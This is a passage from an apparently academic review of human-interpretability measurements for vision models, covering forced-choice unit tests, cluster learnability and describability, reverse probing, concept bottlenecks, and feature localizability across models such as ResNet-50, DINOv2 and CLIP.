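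They ran the task with ordinary units and with directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary came from a method related to sparse autoencoders that describes activations as sums of parts that are never negative. Each direction was derived from the images that most activated one of the ordinary units, so the two sets were comparable. Across three experiments with 80 units per model, participants scored as follows:

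| Model and reference images | Ordinary units | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, categories not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Matching the categories lowered the score for ordinary ResNet-50 units by only 2.6 points and did not lower the score for dictionary directions at all. Both scores should have dropped much more if participants had relied mainly on sorting by subject. This suggests that people recognise something in the most activating images. However, the researchers checked the trials by hand and concluded that their control had only partly worked. Broad categories still allow easy contrasts, such as fish versus dogs when both count as animals.

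The two controls are consistent with each other. Elimination can raise a participant's accuracy up to ten points above chance when the most activating images contain no information, but participants may rarely need it when those images are informative. Neither experiment recorded how people reached their answers, so how often they use elimination in an ordinary trial is unknown.

### What remains of the earlier results

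Photographs helped participants more than synthetic pictures did, even when participants saw no least activating images. When Borowski and colleagues showed only a single highly activating image, participants were right 73% of the time with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic picture. Most of the 2020 trials could not establish this, because they also included least activating images of the same kind as the most activating ones, so photographs could have made it easier to rule out the wrong answer as well as to recognize the right one.

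The occlusion experiment is also largely unaffected. It used only strongly activating references, and the group that saw no references scored 60%, so the baseline was measured rather than assumed to be 50%. The gain of six to eight points therefore directly estimates how much the explanations helped, though only for one older network and one kind of intervention.

For ResNet-50, people who had seen nothing informative about what activates the unit still scored ten points above chance. The figure of about 80% for nine models therefore cannot be read as a 30-point gain from the explanations. Small differences between models are not meaningful either, since seven of the nine have no measured baseline.

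The conclusion that larger models and datasets bring no great improvement is more robust. If the other baselines also lie between 50% and 60%, correcting for them changes the gap between any two models by at most ten points. Zimmermann and colleagues had chosen ten points in advance as a difference large enough to matter in practice, so the data could hide a moderate improvement, but not a dramatic one. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later automated the task, and Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* reports that the automated score falls as classification accuracy rises across 835 models. However, the automated task may reward the same shortcut.

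A more serious limit is that the 2023 comparison covers only single units. In the matched experiments, ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same when people judged ordinary units, but ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher when they judged dictionary directions. Colin and colleagues also found that ResNet-50's dictionary directions were spread over more units, as expected if it stores more features in superposition. Larger models could therefore have learned clearer features that can't be found by examining one unit at a time. The nine models also include no encoder trained on images alone, such as the DINO family. Colin and colleagues included such encoders in their main 2026 study, which asked people to point to a feature or describe it instead of making a forced choice.

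The drop in accuracy on less extreme images needs a more careful reading than it had in 2023. Elimination probably also gets harder on these images, because the weakly activating image no longer comes from the very bottom of the ranking and so looks less like the weakly activating reference images. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing this shortcut, which would mean that people understood less at the easy level than their scores suggested, and that the drop exaggerates how much understanding they lost. The control experiment used only the easy level, so it cannot settle how much of the drop comes from losing the shortcut. Either way, people's low accuracy at the harder levels shows that after seeing a unit's most and least activating images, they could not reliably predict its response to images just outside those extremes.

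## Can people learn the groupings a model forms, and put them into words?

The comparison of nine models left out encoders trained on images alone. These encoders place similar images close together and so form groups that nobody has named. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) introduced two measures of whether people can understand these groups. Learnability is how well people recognise another member of a group after seeing examples, and describability is how well they do so from a short description alone.

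### Two choice tasks

The groups of ImageNet photographs came from two self-supervised encoders, SeLa and MoCo. SeLa sorts images into 3,000 clusters as part of its training. MoCo produces only vectors, so the researchers divided these into 3,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average.

In a learnability trial, a participant sees ten random images from a cluster and two new images, one from the same cluster and one from outside it. The participant picks the one that fits the ten better. Learnability is the share of correct choices:

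C(X) = E[ z = h(X̂, x_z, x_1−z) ]

X is the cluster, X̂ is the ten examples, x₀ is the new member, and x₁ is the distractor from outside the cluster. A coin toss sets *z* to 0 or 1, which decides whether the member or the distractor comes first. The participant's answer *h* is a guess at *z*, and E is the average score over trials, where a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

Describability replaces the examples with a description *D*:

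C(X, D) = E[ z = h(D, x_z, x_1−z) ]

Chance is 50% for both.

Earlier studies showed people the images in a group and asked what, if anything, they had in common. Such answers are hard to check. For a cluster of indoor volleyball games, "sport", "volleyball" and "people in a hall" are all true, and someone who sees the pattern but can't find a word for it gets no credit. In the choice task, the model's clusters determine which answer is right, so nobody has to judge the wording. The task also tests whether a description is specific enough. "Sport" is true of the volleyball cluster but would not help anyone reject a photograph of a tennis match.

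The score still depends on the distractor. Laina and colleagues drew it either at random from outside the cluster or from the most similar cluster, the one with the closest average vector.

### Good at the topic, poor at the boundary

They grouped the results by purity, which measures how closely a cluster matches ImageNet's 1,000 labels:

purity = 1 − H / log 1000

*H* is the entropy of the labels within the cluster. A cluster whose images all have the same label has purity 1, and one split evenly between two labels has purity 0.90. A cluster spread evenly over about 32 labels still has purity 0.5.

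For each range of purity, online participants judged ten clusters per encoder, with 20 trials per cluster and three people per trial. They chose correctly in the following percentages of trials:

| Purity | SeLa, random distractor | SeLa, similar distractor | MoCo, random distractor | MoCo, similar distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
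| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.5 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

With random distractors, people scored below 90% only on the least pure clusters, many of which consisted of blurry or grainy pictures. They scored 99.0% on 20 of ImageNet's categories and almost as well on clusters that mix dozens of labels. For example, one SeLa cluster shows babies, for which ImageNet has no label, and the most common label in the cluster is "bassinet". A low match with existing labels is therefore a poor reason to call a cluster meaningless. The two encoders' clusterings also resembled each other more than either resembled ImageNet's labels.

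With distractors from the most similar cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. If people guess whenever they can't see the difference, a score of 64% means they saw it in about 28% of trials. The three people who judged each trial often disagreed, which suggests they were guessing more than following the same wrong rule. Small differences between rows mean little, because each figure is based on only ten clusters.

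Most likely, people had learned the general topic of a cluster but not the boundary that the model draws around it. SeLa has separate clusters for indoor and beach volleyball. Someone who has learned only "volleyball" from ten images of indoor games can reject a teapot, but has to guess when the distractor is a beach game. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) supports the part about topics. It compared clusters of image vectors with broad categories that people had assigned, and found that encoders trained without labels by contrasting images matched those categories about as well as supervised encoders did.

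However, participants had little chance to learn the cluster's boundary. All ten reference images came from inside the cluster, and the only image they saw from outside it was the distractor. Ten images of indoor volleyball could belong to a cluster of indoor volleyball, all volleyball or all team sports. Adding images from the neighbouring cluster would have shown participants which difference mattered. The researchers mention adding images from outside the cluster as a possible variant but did not try it.

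Some boundaries may also not be worth learning. The algorithm made three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels, so it probably split some natural groups. Laina and colleagues found that the most similar cluster often showed nearly or exactly the same thing, so even very pure, easily interpreted clusters could score badly. They conclude that the score with similar distractors is not, on its own, a good measure of a cluster's coherence. Repeating the clustering from different starting points, and testing people only on pairs of images that always end up in different clusters, would help separate real distinctions from arbitrary ones.

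Whether a grouping is too fine also depends on the purpose. A comparison method in *LevelFirst* (2026), a study of interactive image clustering, uses a language model to determine whether two groups belong together at one of three levels: the same breed or model, the same kind of object, or the same broad category. Two clusters of dogs can be separate at the first level but belong together at the other two. But someone who wants to predict which cluster an encoder will put an image in needs the encoder's actual boundaries, however arbitrary they are.

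### Replacing the examples with a sentence

For the describability test, the descriptions came either from people or from a program. The program first wrote a caption for every image. It then chose the caption that was, on average, close in meaning to the others in its cluster and far from those of other clusters. Participants could answer only one question per cluster per day, so that they would not learn the cluster from the test images. The distractors were random. The percentages of correct choices were:

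| Purity | SeLa, human description | SeLa, automatic | MoCo, human description | MoCo, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 90.7 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 96.5 | 92.7 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 97.3 |

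A sentence describing a cluster was usually almost as good as ten example pictures. For SeLa's least pure clusters the sentence was better, at 84.2% against 71.8%, because a phrase such as "low quality photo" names something people may overlook in the pictures. For MoCo's least pure clusters, the examples worked better than either kind of description.

These scores show that the descriptions convey the topic. Nobody tested the descriptions with similar distractors, but other results in the paper suggest that they would have done badly. The program wrote only 2,136 different captions for SeLa's 3,000 clusters, and a shared caption cannot help anyone tell clusters apart. It described 27 clusters as "biological species perched on a branch". It also tended to name objects when the images had something else in common. For example, it called a cluster of felt-like materials "tennis ball".

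In another test, the researchers entered each description into an image search engine and had SeLa assign the resulting pictures to clusters. With automatic descriptions, SeLa rated the picture found for a cluster as a better match than one found for a random other cluster in about 91% of comparisons. But for the clusters that people had judged, it put only 12.6% of the pictures into exactly the right cluster, compared with 18.4% when people wrote the descriptions. Differences between web pictures and ImageNet photographs probably account for some of the errors, but the gap between the two tasks is what one would expect if the descriptions gave a cluster's topic but not the boundary between it and similar clusters.

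Researchers have since made describing the boundary between groups a task of its own. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) defines set difference captioning as writing a description that is more true of one set of images than of another. For example, if both sets show horses but only the first shows races, the description should be "horse racing events" rather than "horses". Fine distinctions remained hard for such systems, and *ImageSet2Text* (2025) gives the example of telling buttercream-topped cupcakes from fondant-topped ones.

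### Reverse probing

Testing people is slow, and the 2020 experiments needed more than 25,000 participants for two encoders. Two years later, Laina and colleagues proposed reverse probing, a measure that uses existing labels instead of participants. A reverse probe works in the opposite direction to a linear probe: it predicts the vector from the labels, or more precisely, the cluster that contains the vector. Replacing each vector with its cluster number is called quantization. The measure is the mutual information between clusters and labels:

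I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels)

Harding used this same quantity. Here it compares the uncertainty about an image's cluster before and after one knows all the image's labels. The average loss of a linear predictor on new images again gives only a lower bound on it.

If the four clusters in the earlier example (red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles) are equally large, and therefore equally likely, identifying one takes two bits.

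| Known labels | Uncertainty left | Information |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| shape | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| colour | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| shape and colour | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Together, the labels fully account for the clusters. This holds even where a linear probe for colour scores at chance, because the reverse probe only requires each cluster to have a consistent combination of labels.

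A real example of this is MoCo-v2, a later version of MoCo, which had two clusters of French horn images that couldn't be told apart using ImageNet's labels. Adding labels for people and body parts made the difference predictable, because it depended on whether someone was in the picture.

To get enough labels, the researchers used other trained models to detect objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic styles in ImageNet images. They then divided each encoder's vectors into 1,000 clusters and normalised the information to a score with a maximum of 100. The table shows a selection of the results, with the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe for comparison.

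| Encoder | Network | Linear probe accuracy (%) | Reverse probing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| SeLa-v1 | ResNet-50 | 61.5 | 59.9 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| SwAV (800 epochs) | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| DeepCluster-v2 (400 epochs) | ResNet-50 | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| MoCo-v3 | ResNet-50 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| OBoW | ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| Supervised | ResNet-50 | – | 83.2 |
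| MoCo-v3 | vision transformer | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| DINO | vision transformer | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| Supervised | vision transformer | – | 94.4 |

The linear probe and reverse probing rankings broadly agree, but DINO and SwAV led on the linear probe and fell behind on reverse probing. MoCo-v3 came first among the ResNet-50 encoders on three of the four versions of the measure. Vision transformers scored much higher than ResNet-50 networks. Methods that sort images into clusters during training tended to do better than others with similar probe accuracy. A measure based on clusters may favour these methods, but that would not explain the result for MoCo-v3, which does not train that way.

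A high score means that the available labels account for the groupings, so the score depends heavily on which labels are available. They include the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which gives the supervised encoders an advantage because they were trained to predict those labels. Much of the progress among self-supervised methods also came from closer agreement with the ImageNet labels. With those labels alone, MoCo-v1 scored 47.7 and MoCo-v3 scored 67.7. Adding scene labels raised MoCo-v1's score by 2.9 points and MoCo-v3's by only 0.3.

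What the labels don't explain could be a pattern that nobody labelled, an error by one of the labelling models, or an arbitrary boundary between clusters. The score also rises with the number of clusters, so comparisons need to use the same number, although the ranking stayed mostly the same with 1,000 clusters or more. The test doesn't involve human participants, so a high score shows that a description using known labels exists, but not that a person could find or use it.

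### Training a model to represent images in words

A more recent approach makes words part of the representation from the start. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to propose concepts that distinguish images from one another. It writes 16 descriptions of each image, and a separate CLIP model scores them:

R(c, x) = log [ exp(t · v / τ) / Σ exp(t · v′ / τ) ]

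Here *t* is CLIP's vector for description *c*, *v* is its vector for image *x*, and the sum runs over the vectors *v′* of all 1,300 images in the batch, including *x*. The constant τ controls how much differences in similarity affect the score. A description scores well if it fits its own image better than it fits the other images. This resembles a describability trial with 1,299 distractors and CLIP in place of the participant.

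Training then makes the vision-language model more likely to write the higher-scoring descriptions, and the cycle repeats ten times without using labels. Afterwards, the model's descriptions of the training images supply a fixed bank of concepts, such as "dark wing bars". Each image is represented by its list of CLIP similarities to these concepts. A linear classifier, trained with labels, tests how useful the list is.

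Xiang and colleagues trained the concept writer on 1,300 photographs of plants and animals and used it unchanged on eight datasets. The table compares its accuracy (in per cent) with that of the untrained writer and the best of four earlier concept-based methods.

| Dataset | Untrained writer | Best earlier method | S²COPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 71.2 | 73.9 | 85.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 74.8 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
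| Galaxy10 (galaxies) | 54.1 | 53.6 | 66.5 |
| Gravity Spy (gravitational-wave data) | 60.8 | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 65.3 | 71.0 | 79.3 |
| OrganCMNIST (CT scans) | 68.1 | 78.9 | 91.4 |
| OrganMNIST3D (CT scans) | 58.4 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| FairFace (age groups) | 50.6 | 53.5 | 59.0 |

Ten volunteers also compared lists of concepts for 39 images and preferred the trained writer's list to the untrained writer's in 96.4% of cases. They were asked which list described the object more accurately and in more detail, but they did not have to use a list to identify an image. The 2020 choice tasks were designed to replace this kind of judgement.

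A test on skin lesions is more informative because it used the words to decide which training images to remove. In a collection of 29,967 images, coloured calibration patches appeared next to benign lesions, so a classifier could learn to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The concept writer produced phrases such as "orange circular marker", although it was given no information about the patches. The researchers used labels for the affected group of images to select the relevant concepts, then removed every training image that matched those concepts. Of the images removed, 95.5% contained a patch.

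Pasting a patch into a correctly classified picture of a malignant lesion made the classifier call it benign in 74.9% of cases before retraining and 59.9% after. The concepts exposed a real fault, but removing the images flagged using them corrected only a small part of it.

### Explanation or replacement?

S²COPE replaces the representation of an existing encoder such as DINOv3 rather than explaining it. Its concepts come from Qwen3-VL and its scores from CLIP, so they describe what an image shows, not what DINOv3 does with it. Such a replacement may be enough for someone who only needs a classifier they can inspect, provided the classifier relies on what the concept words mean.

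The design does not guarantee this. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's image vector, and the classifier takes a weighted sum of these scores. Its output is therefore also a weighted sum of CLIP's numbers, so the classifier is a linear probe on CLIP. With a large and varied enough concept bank, it could do well even if the words meant nothing.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem in similar models, which predict a label from scores for named concepts. Linear versions reached more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. When the researchers added a non-linear step before the concept scores, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) also found that random words could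 perform as well as the GPT-written descriptions in DCLIP, one of the four methods that S²COPE outperformed.

The choice of concepts affected accuracy in S²COPE. Training the concept writer raised accuracy by 14.6 points on average, even though the trained and untrained writers used the same CLIP model and the same kind of classifier. But training also made the concepts more numerous and varied, which would preserve more of CLIP's vector regardless of what the concepts meant. Xiang and colleagues did not report a comparison with a bank of random phrases of the same size, which would show how much of the gain comes from the concepts' meaning.

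A concept's score can also fail to measure the property it is named after. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines older concept models trained on bird photographs. Classifiers that received only people's annotations of each photograph identified the species at most 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. This comparison is rough because the annotations are noisy. But in one type of model, covering the body part a concept refers to barely changed the concept's score. A score for "curved beak" may therefore reflect the species as a whole.

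One remedy is to give the classifier only a yes or no for whether each concept is present, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) does. This removes the gradations that can carry hidden information. Saralajew and colleagues warn that this is not enough if every training image of a species has the same concept labels, because the combination of yes-or-no values can then identify the species by itself.

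S²COPE's vocabulary could still help explain an existing encoder by supplying the labels for reverse probing. Researchers would cluster DINOv3's vectors and measure how much of the clustering the concepts account for. They would no longer have to choose the labels in advance, but the labels would still not cover patterns that have no word.

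## Why are some learned features harder to understand than others?

People may fail to understand a feature because they have no word for it, because it is active all over the picture, or because it depends on details too fine to see. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how well people understand the features of six vision transformers and looked for properties shared by the models whose features were easier to understand.

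Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models about the size of ViT-B. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the last layer of each model. Each SAE has ten times as many dictionary entries as the vector has numbers.

They used the same photographs for all six models to make the models comparable. They trained a linear classifier for ImageNet's categories on each encoder and, for each photograph, kept the three features that contributed most to the classifier's output. They then removed features that are active on most images, which left between 545 (CLIP) and 1,305 (ViT-B) features per model. They tested many features a few times each because a pilot had shown that this gives a more stable score for a model than testing a few features many times. The results therefore describe models better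 than they describe single features.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Participants saw each feature in three forms: a synthetic picture made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and RISE heatmaps of those photographs. In one task, they then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. Localizability is how well people can do this. With no second photograph to rule out, participants couldn't use the elimination shortcut that raised scores in the forced-choice task.

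The score compares the clicked pixel with the rest of the new photograph's heatmap. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and *m* the same share for the heatmap's mean value. Then

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the mean activation is at the 70th percentile, so *m* is 0.70. A click at the 85th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15/0.30 = 0.75, and a click at the 35th scores 0.25.

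A score of 0.5 corresponds to clicking on a spot with exactly average activation, although Colin and colleagues call it the chance level. Clicking at random gives 0.75 − 0.5 · *m* on average, which is 0.40 in this example. If a feature is active in one small spot, most pixels lie below the mean, so *m* is high and random clicks score even lower. The formula therefore does not give such features a higher baseline score.

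In the other task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. This task used about 300 features per model, sampled evenly across the range of localizability scores. The researchers scored each description by cutting a small square around the heatmap's peak in each of the nine photographs and averaging the CLIP similarity between the text and the squares. They call this score semanticity. Scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with squares from a different feature scored 0.19 on average.

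The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table gives each model's median localizability (multiplied by 100), median semanticity and average confidence.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Semanticity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
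| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and texts | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and texts | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

If the mean is at the 70th percentile, ViT-B's median score corresponds to a click at about the 92nd percentile, and DINOv2's to a click at about the 83rd. So for every model, people had some idea of where the features are active.

All four foundation models scored below both supervised ones on both measures, but CLIP and DINOv3 were less than one point behind ViT-S on localizability. ViT-B scored clearly higher than the foundation models of its size. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are further apart (8.6 points) than DINOv3 and ViT-B (6.4 points), so the type of training alone is a poor predictor of how understandable a model's features are.

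Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although this model had the lowest localizability and the second-lowest semanticity. The confidence ratings differed by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and participants rated their confidence in their descriptions, not in their clicks. Even so, someone who used these ratings to pick the most understandable model would have picked one of the worst. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations.

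### What the easier models have in common

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well models perform at visual tasks and how clear their features are. Accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of −0.48 with localizability and −0.60 with semanticity. For outlining objects, the correlations were −0.54 and −0.77, respectively. For deciding which patches belong to the same object, both were close to zero.

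The strongest link was with how concentrated a feature's activation is. The researchers measured this with the Hoyer formula, applied to the *n* pixel values *x* of a heatmap:

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

For a heatmap of four pixels with the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, both sums are 1, so H = (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. If two values are 1 and two are 0, H is 0.59. If all four values are 1, the fraction is 4/2 and H is 0. The average H over each model's features correlated with localizability at 0.91 and with semanticity at 0.99.

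This is plausible, because people can look for something specific when a feature is active on one small part of each picture, whereas with a diffuse feature they have to guess what large and different regions have in common. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why people located its features better than DINOv2's.

However, the Hoyer formula ignores where the active pixels are, so two active pixels give a score of 0.59 whether they are neighbours or in opposite corners. The researchers therefore also measured how well each heatmap compresses as an image file, since connected regions compress better than scattered dots. This measure's correlation with localizability was in the expected direction but weaker (−0.64) and not significant.

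Localizability was also higher in models that agreed more often with people about broad differences between pictures, with a correlation of 0.84. The comparison used an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. The choice can depend on broad differences, such as telling grass from a buffalo and a spider, or on fine ones, such as those between butterfly species. Colin, Oliver and Serre's short paper on the clicking task, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, lists how often each of six models made the same choice as people. For broad differences, the models did so in 41% to 51% of cases, where chance is 33%.

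Agreement on fine differences did not correlate with localizability. But all six models' agreement scores were between 83.5% and 87.8%, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. A second collection of broad judgements gave a correlation of 0.71, which was not significant.

### How well the result holds up

These correlations come from only six models, so a correlation of −0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.93 to 0.54. Colin and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between interpretability and capability, but their data are also compatible with a fairly strong one. The correlation of −0.77 between semanticity and outlining objects came close to significance (p = 0.07).

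The reported links are also less certain than they look. The paper labels its coefficients as Spearman's, which compare only the order of the models. With six models and no ties, the highest possible values are 1, 0.94, 0.89 and 0.83, so a coefficient cannot be 0.91 or 0.99. The short paper reports the same 0.84 for broad categories, but as an ordinary correlation. The Spearman coefficient calculated from its data is about 0.77, which is not significant. The researchers also acknowledge that locality and agreement with broad categories may vary together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

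Because RISE supplied both the heatmaps that participants saw and the ones used to score their clicks, an error in RISE could affect the ranking. The researchers rescored the same clicks with HSIC, another method based on altering parts of the image:

| Model | RISE | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
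| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |

They conclude that the main pattern does not depend on RISE, and ViT-B still ranks first, with DINOv2 and SigLIP last. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The claim that every foundation model is harder to understand than every supervised one therefore depends on the choice of heatmap.

The SAEs are another possible source of error. Chiaburu and colleagues cite five studies that found SAE features fragile or unstable. To check for this, Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model from a different random start. The share of original features with a reasonably similar counterpart in the second SAE ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. When they counted only those features, CLIP's score fell by 3.3 points and SigLIP's rose by 2.9, but both supervised models still scored higher than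 the rest.

The SAEs also reproduced less of the variation in the supervised models' vectors (about 71%) than in the foundation models' (73% to 90%). If the missing part is the hardest to interpret, the supervised models look easier to interpret than they are. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because the SAE for CLIP reproduced almost as little as the SAE for ViT-B, and CLIP still scored 6.3 points lower.

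CLIP scored the descriptions, so the scores might be biased towards certain models, including CLIP itself. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other image-text models. Each time, ViT-B scored highest among the five models of its size and SigLIP lowest, even when SigLIP was the scorer. The scorers could still share a bias. They all compare a text with what the squares show, so an accurate description such as "everything around the animal" might score badly. The researchers accept that no outside model can establish whether a description captures the feature, but argue that using one scorer for all models at least keeps its bias constant.

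The way the features were chosen is harder to defend, because an ImageNet classifier selected them for all six models, and the supervised models had already learned ImageNet's categories. Fel and colleagues found that in DINOv2, classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth relied on different features, often with little overlap, so the choice of task strongly affects which features are selected. Outlining relied mainly on features for boundaries, and people might find boundaries easier to point to.

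Classification also relied on the features mentioned earlier that are active everywhere except on a particular object. Someone who sees nine photographs of rabbits for such a feature may click on the rabbit, write "rabbit" and feel sure. This would produce DINOv2's combination of high confidence and low scores, but nobody has counted how many of the tested features were of this kind. Colin and colleagues list training data among the factors they did not examine.

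People who don't understand a feature at all will probably still click on the main object. If ViT-B's features are mostly active on the labelled object, this habit alone would raise the model's score. The earlier occlusion experiment measured this kind of habit with a group that saw no reference images. Colin and colleagues report no such group for the clicking task, so it is unclear how much of each score comes from the explanation.

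### Evidence from 162 models

A study that used neither SAEs nor heatmaps supports the link with broad categories. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) calculated how similarly each of 162 models represents every pair of images in a set of 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. They then measured how universal each dimension is, meaning how closely it matches a dimension in each of the other models.

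Online raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension and judged whether the photographs shared a meaning, a visual appearance, both or neither. They rated 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Models with more universal dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across the models.

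Universality had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or model size (0.08). In a small comparison, models trained on a much larger version of ImageNet did not differ in universality from those trained on the standard one. Among models with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. This could help explain ViT-B's lead, since a network trained on labels learns to group images the way people do.

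These raters only had to see something in common, which is easier than predicting where a feature will be active. The study also measured how universal the models' dimensions are, not whether supervised models are easier to understand than foundation models. It does show that the dimensions people can't make sense of are not negligible, since removing one changed a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one.

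### Neurons or directions

People may fail to understand a neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns because a single neuron is the wrong thing to explain. Colin and colleagues tested this with 481 participants in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, the earlier comparison of neurons and dictionary directions in ResNet-50 and VGG16. To find a direction for each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, broke down the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

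In the forced-choice task, people made between a fifth and just over a third fewer errors with directions than with neurons. The directions affected the classifiers' output at least as much as the neurons did, so the gain in clarity did not come from choosing patterns that the classifiers don't use.

The advantage of directions over neurons was larger in deeper layers. Accuracy with directions rose with depth, with correlations of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16, while accuracy with neurons showed no significant trend. This fits the observation that deeper layers contain more polysemantic units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion about AlexNet, another old classifier. It compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

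The choice of unit can also change which model looks easier to understand. VGG16 scored higher than ResNet-50 (89.3% to 87.4%) when an automated version of the forced-choice task tested their neurons. When people did the task, ResNet-50 scored higher, but only on directions. The Hoyer formula, applied to the weights that make up each direction, gave 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, which means that ResNet-50 spreads each pattern over more neurons. This may explain the reversal, because a test of single neurons would then underestimate how understandable ResNet-50 is by more than it does for VGG16.

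The researchers left dictionaries for whole layers to later work. Their 2026 study used them and still found large differences between models, so replacing neurons with directions solves only part of the problem. For DINOv2, a direction may be the wrong unit. If the model's vectors combine positions that lie between typical examples, as Fel and colleagues suggest, an SAE would describe one understandable region with several directions, none of which makes sense on its own.

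### Cues that people cannot see

Some features may be hard to understand because people can barely see the pattern. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, studied a vision transformer trained to tell photographs of faces from computer-generated ones. The model was right 99.97% of the time, but its heatmaps covered almost the whole picture and made little sense to people. The researchers suspected that it relied on very fine variations in brightness that differ between real and generated images but that people hardly notice.

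The detector's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the test images were smoothed with a filter that removes fine detail but keeps edges. The detector therefore depended on something the filter removes, although the test does not identify the exact pattern.

Another check shows why a heatmap explains such a cue poorly. Removing the 20% of pixels that the heatmap ranked highest left accuracy at about 99%, while removing 20% of pixels at random reduced it to chance. The random gaps disturbed the fine pattern across the whole image, but the highest-ranked pixels lay close together, so removing them left the rest of the pattern intact. The cue had no particular location, so no click could have located it correctly.

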